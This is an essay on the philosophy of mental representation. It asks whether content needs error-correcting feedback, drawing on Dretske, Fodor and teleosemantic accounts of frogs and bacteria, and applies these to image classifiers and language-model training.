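# Does representational content require error-correcting feedback from the world?

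## What the question asks: content, error and feedback

Beliefs, perceptions, sentences, maps and instrument readings are all about something, and each can be right or wrong about it. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, a term Franz Brentano revived in 1874, and they call a state that has it a representation. They don't agree on how a physical thing, such as a pattern of firing in a brain or a list of numbers in a computer, comes to be about anything outside itself.

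One proposal is that a system's states have content only if the system can find out from the world that they are wrong and correct them. Other philosophers set weaker conditions. Some require a history in which natural selection or learning shaped the state, some a lawful link between the state and its object, and some, at least for words, a place in a chain of speakers. The dispute first focused on frogs, bacteria and imaginary duplicates of people. It now includes language models, which learn to produce text from enormous quantities of writing, and for them it is much less clear what should count as feedback from the world.

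### A fuel gauge stuck at full

Suppose a car's fuel gauge has jammed at full while the tank is nearly empty. The needle's position is the vehicle, the physical state that carries a content. In a brain, the vehicle might be a firing pattern; in an artificial neural network, it might be an activation vector, a list of numbers that the network computes between input and output. The content is the condition under which the needle's position is correct, which is that the tank is full. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, calls this a "satisfaction condition" and says that a representation has its effects through its vehicle. Here, the needle's angle leads the driver to pass the filling station. The same angle on the temperature dial next to it would mean that the engine is hot, so a vehicle's shape does not by itself fix its content.

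A state misrepresents when its content does not fit the world, whether or not the system can detect the mismatch. A fuel gauge that reads full when the tank is not full misrepresents, even though it cannot detect the error. The driver discovers the error when the engine dies, but the needle still points to full.

The gauge, however, gets its content from people, namely the engineers who gave it its job and the drivers who read it. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, explains why not all content can come from people in this way. A word plausibly gets its meaning from what people take it to mean, but if their thoughts also needed an interpreter, the explanation would never end. At least some mental representations must therefore have content that doesn't depend on an interpreter. The dispute about feedback is mainly about this underived content. If derived content were enough,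 any printed map would show that content doesn't require error-correcting feedback, since a map represents a place but never corrects itself.

### Why correlation seems too little

The natural first theory is that a state is about whatever it reliably goes with. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) developed a strict version of this idea. A fuel gauge's reading carries the information that there is petrol left only if, given the reading, the probability of petrol in the tank is 1. Dretske concluded that a signal cannot carry false information, since if the tank is empty, no reading can carry the information that it contains petrol. A jammed needle therefore carries no information about the petrol, whereas a stranded driver would say that the gauge was wrong.

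A looser version, on which the needle is about anything that makes it point to full, does no better. A full tank and a jammed bearing can both do this, so the needle's content becomes "the tank is full or the bearing has jammed", which is true in either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes how, on a crude causal theory, every would-be error widens the content until it is no longer an error. Something has to separate the causes a state is supposed to have from its other causes. Feedback is an obvious candidate, since success and failure sort cases into good and bad.

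Philosophers give several reasons for tying content to the possibility of error. In later work quoted in Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content*, Dretske says that only a system that can get things wrong has "something approximating meaning" when it gets them right. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, likewise use the capacity for error to distinguish a representation from a mere causal effect or reflex. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, argue that learning from a mistake makes no sense unless there was a misrepresentation to learn from.

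Nothing so far gives the system a role in correcting errors. Requiring that a system be able to discover its errors is much stronger than requiring that its states can be wrong. The stuck gauge can be wrong, but it cannot discover that it is. A philosopher who thinks content requires error detection therefore needs an additional argument.

### Four demands under one word

"Feedback from the world" can mean at least four things. Past feedback is earlier success or failure that shaped a system's present states. Error detection is the system's own capacity to register that one of its states is wrong. Repair happens when the system changes a state, or how it produces such states, because it has registered an error. Live feedback consists of signals that reach the system from its surroundings while it operates, as opposed to recorded data.

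A thermostat has live feedback. In the old-fashioned kind, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools and closes the furnace switch, then bends back and opens it as the furnace warms the room. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, sets out Dretske's view that the strip represents the temperature because the designer gave it the function of indicating the temperature. Engineers call the gap between the room's temperature and the setting an error, but this error is in the room's temperature, not in the strip's reading. If the strip warps with age and registers three degrees too low, the thermostat will keep overheating the room by three degrees, and nothing in it will detect the mistake.

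A printed map is the opposite case. Past feedback shaped it, but only through the people who surveyed, checked and redrew it. Printed copies get no further correction, so if a flood carries away a bridge, the map still shows it.

Compare a woman who believes that the bakery shuts at six but finds the door locked at half past five. She notices that she was wrong and drops the belief. If she also stops trusting the website that gave her the time, she corrects how she forms beliefs as well as the belief itself.

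| | Past feedback | Error detection | Repair | Live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a warped strip | None of its own; a designer chose the strip | No | No | Yes |
| Printed map | Yes, through its makers | No | No | No |
| Person correcting a mistaken belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The woman at the bakery detects and repairs her error using live feedback, so her case hides two further distinctions. Repair by definition includes detection, but an error can be detected without being repaired. Someone who has measured the two lines in a familiar visual illusion knows that they are equal and still sees one as longer. Detection can also happen without live feedback. A person lying in the dark can notice, without any new signal from outside, that two of her beliefs contradict each other and so at least one is false, though she can't tell which from the contradiction alone.

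### Necessary, decisive, or only evidence

Philosophers' claims about feedback also differ in strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article separates two questions that any theory of content has to answer: what makes a state a representation at all, and what gives it one content rather than another. Philosophers who say that feedback is necessary for content are addressing the first question, while those who say that feedback settles which content a state has are addressing the second.

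Whether feedback is necessary for content and whether it determines which content a state has are separate questions. Suppose a rat learns, through rewards of food, to press a bar when a light comes on. On Dretske's account, as Stich reports it, this conditioning turns an inner state of the rat into a representation, because the state comes to control the pressing because of what it indicates. Stich then asks what the state represents. It correlates with the light, but also with the closing of the switch that turns on the light and with the availability of food for pressing the bar. The training rewarded the rat in exactly the cases where all three held. Feedback might therefore be necessary for the state to have content without determining which content it has. Feedback might also fix the content of learned states while other states get theirs from somewhere else, as the thermostat's strip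 gets its content from a designer.

A much weaker claim is that feedback and correction are only evidence of content. Millière and Buckner describe such a test for language models. Suppose a model produces a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a feature off the model's activations, and check whether it classifies the subject as plural. They can then shift the activations towards "singular" and see whether the model produces a singular verb. If it does, that is "defeasible evidence" that the model had misrepresented the subject's number. The evidence is not conclusive, because the test presupposes an independent theory of what the activations are supposed to represent. The test also doesn't require the model to detect or correct its own error, since the researchers do both.

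The question of whether feedback is necessary for content has a separate reading for each of the four demands, and a counterexample to one reading may not refute another. For instance, a creature that never notices its mistakes would be a counterexample to the demand for error detection if its states had content. It would not be a counterexample to the demand for past feedback if evolution had shaped those states.

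### Three families of account

On informational accounts, a state has its content because it depends, lawfully or statistically, on what it is about. To allow for error, these accounts usually add a condition that distinguishes the causes that determine content from other causes.

Teleosemantics derives a state's content from the selected function of the state, or of the mechanism that makes or uses it. A selected function is the effect that explains, through evolution or learning, why the state or mechanism persists. Error is then a kind of malfunction, as when a heart fails to pump.

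On causal-historical accounts of words and concepts, a name refers to whatever is at the start of the chain of uses through which the speaker acquired it. So a speaker can refer to a thing while being largely ignorant or mistaken about it.

Teleosemantics builds in past feedback, because selection works through success and failure, but none of the three families as such requires a system to be able to detect its own errors. Buckner has proposed a theory in which self-correction is central. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, a state is about whatever the agent's self-correction tends to make that state track more reliably over time.

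### How engineers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a number called its weight. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, each layer combines these numbers according to the weights, and the last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. How the network processes an input depends on its architecture and its weights, and training sets the weights.

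It begins with pre-training, which adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the next item in recorded data. The network receives a stretch of text and computes

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1}),$$

and the training program looks up which token in fact came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token: about 0.1 if the probability was 0.9, about 4.6 if it was 0.01. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Millière and Buckner put the amount of text at often trillions of words, from websites, books and other sources.

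Pre-training involves a vast amount of error correction, but it corrects the network's predictions against the training text. If a web page names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the update makes "Sydney" more probable in that context, and the network receives no signal from Australia itself. But people who had dealings with Australia wrote many of the pages that name its capital, and most of those pages name Canberra. Much of the disagreement among philosophers about these systems is over whether such indirect correction is feedback from the world or only from text.

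After pre-training, a model continues text plausibly but follows instructions poorly. Developers usually train it next on examples of good conversation, then use preference tuning, in which people rank or rate alternative answers and further training makes the higher-rated outputs more probable. This signal depends on what the raters know and what they like. Outcome training replaces the rating with a checked result, such as whether a program passes its tests, a sum is correct, or a robot arm lifts a block. It then raises the probability of the steps that led to success.

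After that, the developers normally keep the weights fixed while people use the model. The model can still receive new text, such as a user's objection, a search result, or an error message from a program it has just run. This text changes the activations, and so the answer, for as long as it remains in the model's input, but it doesn't change the weights. A finished model can therefore receive live feedback and withdraw a wrong answer without any lasting change in how it produces answers.

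Engineers routinely call activation vectors "representations". Landau and Keren (2026) do not object to this usage in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, but they point out that a representation in this sense is simply an internal encoding that a model can use, and that its usefulness does not yet determine what it is about. Millière and Buckner warn against the opposite mistake of inferring that a network does nothing but predict tokens because engineers trained it to predict them. A training objective does not completely describe the resulting system.

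### Content without understanding or consciousness

Saying that a state has content does not imply that its owner has a mind. The fuel gauge has borrowed content but understands nothing about petrol. Understanding has no agreed definition, but it usually involves drawing conclusions from contents, applying them to new cases and seeing how they bear on one another. Dretske found traces of intentionality in voltmeters and thermometers, and held that people differ from these instruments in how they process and use the information they receive.

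Whether a state has content is also a separate question from whether it is conscious. Shea gives the example of a pedestrian who keeps her footing and avoids collisions while her mind is elsewhere. Her brain tracks the path and the people around her, and works out how to adjust her gait, using states that are about the street but that she need not be aware of. Millière and Buckner also treat the two questions separately for language models. They report an emerging consensus that current models are unlikely to be conscious, but consider it an open empirical question whether those models represent the world.

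Some researchers use "representation" more strictly, only for conscious, deliberate thinking about things that are not present, as in planning or imagination. In that sense, thermostats and language models have no representations, regardless of what feedback they had.

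## A cow taken for a horse in the dark: informational accounts

Informational accounts have the most difficulty explaining ordinary mistakes. Suppose a woman looks over a gate at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. Let HORSE be the brain state that fires when she thinks she is looking at a horse. She has made an error if HORSE means "horse", but not if it means "horse or cow in the dark". As with the stuck fuel gauge, a list of the state's causes doesn't settle which it means.

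### Dretske's definition of information

The strict definition that Dretske applied to the fuel gauge comes from his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. In full, a signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ when

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1.$$

Here $k$ is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source, and the second condition requires the signal to add to that knowledge. Suppose a chess player knows that her opponent's knight could have moved to only two squares, because his own pieces block the others. If she hears that it did not go to one of them, she can work out that it went to the other. The probabilities must also reflect a lawful connection. A thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in but not about the room next door, even if both are at 72 degrees, because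 a change next door would not have changed the reading.

Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that an animal is a horse and 0.91 probable that it is brown, yet less than 0.9 probable that it is a brown horse, so it would carry the two pieces of information separately but not together. Information could also be lost along a chain of copies, since two links of 0.91 each can leave a probability of only about 0.83 between the ends. Finally, a probability below 1 doesn't seem to give knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know that a ball is red just because it came from that bag.

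In *Probability and information*, a commentary on the book, Suppes described the requirement as mistaken but not fatal to the general plan. One worry is that hardly anything has a probability of 1, since a voltmeter's spring might always have weakened unnoticed. Dretske replied that talk of information presupposes a background of stable conditions, or "channel conditions", and that possible changes in these don't count. He admitted that what goes into the background is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic.

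A signal that meets the definition usually carries too much information to have a single content. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, it also carries the information that someone is pressing the button. Dretske therefore identified a state's content with its most specific information, the piece that doesn't follow from any other piece the state carries. Cohen, in *Information and Content*, points out that this rule fails when a law of nature makes two properties always occur together. Each piece of information then follows from the other, so neither can be the content.

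### Two cows in a hundred

Now suppose that HORSE fires 100 times, that horses cause 98 of these firings and cows in the dark cause 2, and that the proportions match the lawful probabilities. Then

$$P(\text{horse} \mid \text{HORSE}) = 0.98, \qquad P(\text{horse or cow in the dark} \mid \text{HORSE}) = 1.$$

By Dretske's definition, the state carries the information that there is either a horse or a cow in the dark, but never the information that there is a horse, even on the 98 occasions when there is one. If its content is "horse or cow in the dark", all 100 firings are correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces its best-known form to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor.

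Lowering the probability threshold to 0.95 would allow for error, but it would make the content depend on a number that the theorist picked. HORSE would then carry the information that there is a horse, and because "horse" is more specific than "horse or cow in the dark", it would become the content. The two cows would be errors, as they should be. But suppose that 96 of the 98 horses stood within a hundred metres of the gate. "Horse within a hundred metres" also meets the threshold and is more specific still, so the two distant horses become errors as well. If the threshold is raised to 0.97, they are correct again.

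Another option is to count only firings under good conditions, such as daylight and a clear view. The encyclopedia reports two replies from Fodor. If only horses set off the state in good light, its content could just as well be "horse in good light". And even if it means "horse" by day, the account must still explain why it keeps that meaning at night, when both horses and cows set it off. Cohen adds that good conditions differ from one content to another. For example, looking through a microscope is a good way to check for a paramecium in the room, but not for an aardvark. So one would have to know what a state is about before picking the conditions that are supposed to determine what it is about.

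### A learning period without cows

Dretske's own solution in 1981 was to count only the firings that occur while a learner is acquiring the concept. A teacher shows a child birds and things that aren't birds and tells her when she is right, until some structure in her head responds selectively to birds. The information that this structure carries during the learning period becomes its content. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", she has a false belief, because a structure that developed to register birds has fired at something else. The woman at the gate may likewise have learned about horses close up and in daylight, when only horses set off HORSE. Cows set it off only after that period, so those firings are errors.

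Fodor objected that this ignores what would have happened during training. If a cow had wandered past in the dark on the last evening, it would have triggered HORSE then too. Dretske can't easily dismiss this objection, because by his own definition a coincidental correlation carries no information. If no cow came by at night only because nobody happened to bring one, the perfect record was luck, and the lawful probability of a horse given HORSE was below 1 all along.

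Dretske's treatment of another example makes the objection harder to answer. All water contains oxygen atoms, so every sample that teaches a child the concept of water also carries the information that oxygen is present. To explain why she hasn't acquired the concept of oxygen, he proposes testing her with samples from outside the lesson, such as rust or air, to which she won't respond. What the child would respond to therefore matters in deciding which concept she has. But the woman does respond when given the same test with a cow at night, so by that test her concept is "horse or cow in the dark".

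A defender could say that daylight was one of the channel conditions of the lessons. But it is hard to see what makes daylight a channel condition other than the teacher's intention to teach "horse", and an intention already has content. Cohen lists further difficulties. There is no clear point at which learning stops. The account doesn't explain how innate states could be wrong, since they have no learning period. And a child who has only ever seen pictures of aardvarks can learn a word for aardvarks, although the word was paired with pictures during her learning period.

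Feedback matters less in this account than the story of the child suggests. The teacher's corrections help produce a selective structure, but the structure's correlation with birds fixes its content. A child who developed a structure with the same correlation without being corrected would have the same concept. Dretske also allowed that some of these structures might be present at birth.

### A bacterium, a magnet and the use of reward

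In 1986 Dretske changed his standard of correctness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on teleological theories, he now held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, or carrying information about. On this view, a state that misrepresents is malfunctioning.

Dretske looked for "nature's way of making a mistake" in bacteria that steer by magnetism. According to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006), these bacteria contain chains of magnetic iron minerals and line up with the earth's field like compass needles. In the Northern Hemisphere, swimming towards geomagnetic north takes them down to water with less oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby will make a bacterium of the kind he discussed swim up into oxygen-rich water and die.

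If the function of the bacterium's magnetic chain is to indicate where there is little oxygen, the chain misrepresents the direction when a bar magnet is near. If its function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, it makes no error, because the magnet has changed that field. Natural selection is consistent with both descriptions, since the chain indicated low oxygen by indicating the field. A second detector would not settle which is right. If the bacterium could also find the depths by their dimness, its state might have the function of indicating "local magnetic north or dim light", and this too would be correct near the magnet.

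Dretske concluded that a creature's internal state can determinately represent a distant thing only if the creature can learn any number of new ways of detecting it. A person can learn to recognise a horse by its whinny, its hoofprints or a sign on the stable door. There is then no fixed list of nearer signs that the state could represent instead, and the signs have the horse in common. Philosophers still dispute whether this works. Dretske's account also implies that a creature with only innate detectors cannot misrepresent, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that some perceptual systems are innate.

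The biology of the example is also unsettled. The Woods Hole report describes a bacterium from New England that swims the opposite way from its northern relatives. Science News' *Polar-opposite bacteria swim south in the north* reports that the find casts doubt on the long-standing theory of what magnetic steering achieves. If content depends on function, whether the misled bacterium is in error depends partly on biology that was still disputed twenty years after Dretske wrote.

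By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped open-ended learning as a general condition, but he still required learning for the kind of content that explains behaviour. Reward produces such content by connecting a state to a movement because of what the state already indicates, as with the rat at the bar. Suppose a child learns to run to the gate when HORSE fires, because the owner of the horses lets her ride, while cows never lead to a ride. This gives Dretske a better answer to Fodor, because even if a cow might have set off HORSE while she was learning, those firings would not explain why HORSE now makes her run to the gate.

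Here past feedback divides the causes of a state into those that explain the state's present role and those that don't, which correlation cannot do. The child still doesn't need to detect her errors. If she runs to the gate one night and the cow wanders off before she gets there, she may never find out that there was no horse, but on this account she was still wrong.

But Dretske kept his strict notion of indicating, so if cows cause even 2 firings in 100, HORSE never indicated horses and the reward had no indicator to recruit. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although he thinks the failure points towards a better theory. The natural repair is to require only that the state occurred with horses often enough to make running to the gate worthwhile. The rewards then largely determine the content.

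### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he published in 1987, relies on neither training nor functions. Cows in the dark set off HORSE only because they look like horses and horses set it off. If horses stopped doing so, cows would stop too. But the woman could learn to tell the two apart at night, and then cows would no longer set off HORSE while horses still did. The link from cows depends on the link from horses, and not the other way round. In the encyclopedia's formulation, HORSE means "horse" if

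1. it is a law that horses cause HORSE,
2. anything else that causes HORSE does so only because horses do, and not the reverse, and
3. this dependence holds at a single time.

The third condition rules out links that are more basic only because they came first. A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell does so because food made it salivate earlier, but its salivation doesn't mean "food".

The theory doesn't require feedback. Learning is relevant only as one way to imagine the link from cows being broken, and the woman never actually has to learn anything. It also doesn't matter how she acquired the state or whether anyone ever corrected her. Fodor did remark that frogs cannot recover from their errors, but recovery is not one of the three conditions.

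It is less clear that the dependence runs only one way. In *Covariance II*, Cummins considers someone who mistakes shrews for mice, and his argument also applies to horses and cows. Both animals trigger HORSE through a horse-like look, so the chain could break in three places.

| What changes | Do horses still set off HORSE? | Do cows in the dark? |
|---|---|---|
| Horse-like looks no longer set it off | No | No |
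| Cows no longer look like horses | Yes | No |
| Horses no longer look like horses | No | Yes |

To get his result, Fodor has to imagine the first change when he asks what would happen if horses stopped setting off HORSE, and the second when he asks the same about cows. If he imagined the third change instead, cows would still set off HORSE when horses no longer did. Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against using a different change for each question, but he finds it hard to believe that a state's meaning depends on such a contrivance. He also points out that some things look alike even to experts. Anything that stopped one of them from setting off the state would also stop the other, so the dependence would run both ways.

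Other critics deny that the second condition ever holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on causal theories describes Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa's objection that a well-placed electrode could presumably trigger almost any brain state, whether or not horses can. Another objection concerns why foxes, say, should be able to cause a chemical event in the brain only because dogs can. The obvious explanation is that the event means "dog" and foxes remind people of dogs, but this presupposes the meaning that the theory is supposed to explain.

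An error that everyone makes all the time is a problem for both Fodor and Dretske. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, considers the possibility that nothing is really coloured, so that colour experience misrepresents objects in the same way every time. If a state's content comes from what it tracks, it is hard to see how the state could always be wrong. She also criticises teleosemantics, so adding a history of success to the account doesn't obviously remove the difficulty.

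### A classifier trained on labelled photographs

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and assigns a probability to each label on a list. Suppose engineers collect photographs of farm animals, have people label them, and adjust the network's weights until it gives a high probability to the right label. They then stop adjusting the weights and connect the network to a camera beside a field. One night a cow walks past, and the network gives "horse" the highest probability. We will call the activation vector that produced this output H.

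*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about how to interpret neural networks' internals, contains a similar case, in which a classifier classifies a raccoon as a cat. One of the speakers says this is an error only by the standard that people bring to it. That seems right for derived content, since the engineers built the classifier to sort animals. It is harder to say whether H is about horses apart from anyone's intentions.

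A reader who commented on the dialogue proposed a test that doesn't use a human standard: a "horse" state is wrong about a cow if it leads to a false prediction, for example about what a torch would show. This test works for the woman at the gate, who would be surprised by what the torch showed, but not for this classifier, which labels each photograph without predicting anything about the next one.

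Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take a more favourable view of such networks. They think that if a probe can tell from the activations alone, almost 100 per cent of the time, whether a cat is in view, the activations likely represent the cat. Dretske's 1981 account requires the full 100 per cent, but Goldstein and Levinstein note that some later theorists ask only that a state raise the probability of what it represents. H meets that condition for horses, but also for certain patterns of pixels and for the label "horse", so the test leaves three candidates for what H represents.

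One way to choose between them is to change one while holding the others fixed. If a model horse replaces the real one in front of the camera and produces exactly the same pixels, H stays the same. With fixed weights, an ordinary classifier's activations are a mathematical function of the pixel values, so H guarantees that the photograph belongs to a certain set of pixel patterns, but not that there is an animal. On the 1981 definition, then, H is about pixels.

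Fodor's theory does no better. If farmers dyed all their horses green, horses might stop producing the usual patterns, but the patterns would still produce H. If the patterns stopped producing H, horses would stop producing it too. The link from horses to H depends on the link from the patterns to H, so under the theory H means "horse-like pixels". The encyclopedia raises the same difficulty for dogs and the way they look. It adds that if each look has its own link to the state, no single link is basic and the theory assigns no content at all. Horses can at least produce a person's HORSE state through sound and touch as well as sight, whereas everything that reaches the classifier comes through one grid of pixels.

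Dretske's 1986 condition also counts against the finished network. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and if each is a whole number from 0 to 255, there are $256^{150{,}528}$ possible images. Because this number is finite and the weights are fixed, the images that produce H form a fixed list of nearer signs, which is what Dretske wanted to exclude. The network could add new patterns to the list only during training.

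H depends on pixels at present and on labels through its history. Changing the label on a photograph now has no effect on H, because the finished network doesn't receive labels. But if the labellers had labelled every horse "cow" and every cow "horse", the same training would have produced a network whose "horse" output responded to cows. Fodor's theory considers only present links, so it takes no account of the labels. On Dretske's 1988 view, the labels matter if training on them counts as the kind of learning he had in mind, because they explain why H came to control the output "horse".

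Whether the animals themselves influenced the training depends on how the labellers worked. Suppose the training set includes 100 night photographs in which the animal looks like a horse, and 2 of them show cows. If the labellers saw only the photographs, they probably wrote "horse" on all 100. Nothing in the training then favoured "horse" over "looks like a horse in a photograph" as the content of H, and when H responds to a cow at night, it does what the training rewarded. But suppose a farmer walked up to each animal before labelling it. The two cows are then labelled "cow", and training penalises the network whenever it gives "horse" a high probability for either of them. Here the animals corrected the network through the farmer, and when H responds to a cow, it violates the standard that shaped H.

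If every photograph of a horse also showed a fence, the farmer's labels would still not separate horses from fences, just as the rat's rewards did not separate the light from the switch. Engineers could use photographs of fences without horses, and of horses without fences, to test for a response to fences, as Dretske tested for oxygen.

Better labels also can't add a difference that the photographs lack. If the 2 cows and the 98 horses are indistinguishable in the dark, the network gets the lowest average penalty by giving "horse" a probability of 0.98 every time. That probability is accurate for the group, and one cow doesn't show it to be false. The network is clearly wrong about the cow only if its most probable label counts as its answer, and the engineers chose to treat it that way when they connected the network to the camera.

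## A frog that snaps at pellets: teleosemantic accounts

A frog will flick out its tongue at a passing fly, but also at a lead pellet of about the same size rolled past it. Snapping at the pellet looks like a mistake, as in the case of the cow at the gate, although nobody taught the frog what to snap at. On teleosemantic accounts, the standard for what counts as a mistake comes from the evolutionary history of frogs. Frogs snap at small moving things because doing so fed their ancestors, so these accounts count snapping at a pellet, which isn't food, as a mistake.

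Dretske also appealed to functions, but he still required a state to have guaranteed what it represents. The accounts below drop that requirement, and they disagree with one another about whether a frog that snaps at a pellet is making a mistake.

### What sets off the tongue

*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reported that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food if the food doesn't move. It chooses food only by size and movement, so almost any small moving object can fool it. To find out what the eye sends to the brain, the researchers recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve while magnets moved objects around the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of the frog's eye.

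One of the four kinds of fibre they found responds to small dark objects with a curved or pointed outline. A fibre covering about 7 degrees of the visual field responded to a dark square 8 degrees wide if a corner entered first, but not if a straight edge did. The researchers also moved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye and got no response. The fibre fired strongly when they moved only a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

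In the photograph test, a fly-sized object on a magnet set off the fibre, and nothing in the results suggests that a real fly would have worked better. Lettvin and colleagues were nonetheless tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

Philosophers usually simplify the rest of the frog's brain to a single signal, here called SNAP, which the visual system produces and which makes the tongue strike. They then ask what SNAP represents.

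### How a part gets its function

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function and thumping is not, for the following reason:

1. The hearts of earlier animals pumped blood.
2. Pumping helped those animals to survive and reproduce, so they left more descendants than rivals whose hearts pumped less well.
3. The descendants inherited the genes for hearts that pump.
4. Animals today therefore have hearts partly because earlier hearts pumped.

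Earlier hearts also thumped, but the noise didn't help their owners, so step 2 excludes it. Karen Neander's 1991 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has the same structure. A part's function is to do what earlier parts of its type did that helped their owners pass on their genes and so led natural selection to favour the genes for that part. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because the four steps concern other hearts.

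*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) also explains how new things can have functions. An item can have a function because it is a copy of earlier items that did something useful, and exists because they did it. It can also inherit a function from the device that made it. An octopus's skin mechanisms have the function of camouflage, so even a pattern that no octopus has displayed before has the function of hiding the animal against the particular seabed it is on. A theory of content built on functions needs something like this inheritance, because people constantly have thoughts that nobody has had before.

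The selection history that determines a trait's function may be fairly recent. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that earlier birds used for flying, but flying is no longer their function. Some philosophers therefore count only recent selection. Even a trait that every animal in a population has can have a recent history of selection, because selection continues as long as harmful mutations arise and their carriers leave fewer offspring.

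Millikan argues that a thing's purpose consists in its history. She considers defining purpose instead by what a thing can do now, such as correct itself through negative feedback, as a heating system with a thermostat does. She replies that such an ability is excellent evidence of a purpose but isn't what gives the thing that purpose, just as turning litmus paper red is evidence that something is an acid but isn't what makes it one.

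### Food, a fly or a moving speck

Millikan's account of content begins with signals between animals. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and the beavers nearby dive. Diving helped earlier beavers when there was danger at that place and time, and otherwise wasted energy. So the splash means that there is danger here now. In general, the mechanisms that use a signal exist because they succeeded in a certain way in the past, and the signal's content is the condition that had to hold for them to succeed in that way. *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2021) says that the receiver's function determines what the signal has to correspond to.

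Inside the frog, the receiver is the tongue mechanism, and its function is to provide food. On the past occasions when it did so, SNAP coincided with food within reach, so SNAP means "frog food there now". It doesn't mean "a certain pattern of light on the retina", because the light itself didn't feed the frog. By the same reasoning, the state of Dretske's magnetic bacterium would be about oxygen rather than magnetism, provided that the steering really is for avoiding oxygen.

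A frog needs oxygen as well as food, but oxygen is there whether or not SNAP occurs, so defenders can exclude it. Infected flies and crows waiting to eat the frog are harder to deal with. Neander objected that on Millikan's account SNAP should mean "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby". Millikan answered that the frog's eye receives no sign of infections or crows, so producing SNAP only in their absence can't be its function. It isn't obvious that this works, because if a moving speck is a good enough sign of food, and most flies are healthy, it is a fair sign of healthy food too.

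*Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) gives a general formula close to Millikan's. Suppose a state $R$ leads to behaviour $B$, and the mechanism using $R$ has the purpose of achieving an end $E$. Then $R$ represents $C$, the condition that ensures that $B$ achieves $E$. But Papineau limits $E$ to the specific job of the mechanism. The heart's specific job is to pump, and it has done this job even if the lungs have failed and the blood carries no oxygen. Similarly, if the tongue's specific job is to get food into the stomach, whatever happens to the frog afterwards is irrelevant. This solves the problem of the crow and perhaps that of the infection. But it may go too far, because a tongue that delivers a pellet has arguably done its own job perfectly, and then even "food" is too specific.

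On Papineau's view, a state can lead to success on one occasion and still be false. He imagines a thirsty monkey that sets off for a dried-up stream and happens to find a pool on the way. The monkey drinks, but its belief was false, because the belief's function was to lead it to water in the stream.

Neander looks at what produces the state rather than at what uses it. On her account, a perceptual state represents what the perceptual system was selected to respond to, and a system can respond only to what causally affects it. A fly's small, dark, moving appearance affects the frog's eye, but its nutritional value does not. Selection can't have favoured a sensitivity to nutrition that no frog's eye ever had, so SNAP means "small, dark, moving thing there". A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore made no perceptual error, even though it gets no meal. Errors are still possible,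 as when frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs.

SNAP is also a response to light on the retina, so Neander has to explain why it isn't about the light. She says selection favoured responding to the light because this was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. Her main argument for the account as a whole comes from vision science, where researchers explain how an animal recognises prey by describing how its visual system first picks out size, shape and motion. Ganson objects that her causal requirement excludes too much, since vision estimates distances from cues that correlate with distance but aren't caused by it.

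Manolo Martínez argues that SNAP represents the natural kind that explains why small dark moving things tend to be nutritious, which would be something like "fly". Nicholas Agar combines the properties that mattered to selection, so that SNAP represents "small, dark, moving frog food". The table compares three of the proposals, using a beetle as an example of something edible that isn't a fly.

| What the frog snaps at | "Frog food" (Millikan) | "Fly" (Martínez) | "Small, dark, moving thing" (Neander) |
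|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Edible beetle | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| Lead pellet | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| Experimenter's hand, after brain damage | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

### What the disagreement shows

These philosophers agree about what happened to frogs. Fodor argued that the frogs' history doesn't settle their dispute about what the frog represents. If all the flies in the pond were small dark moving things and nothing else was, the history would fit both "fly" and "small dark moving thing", just as the rat's rewards fitted both the light and the switch.

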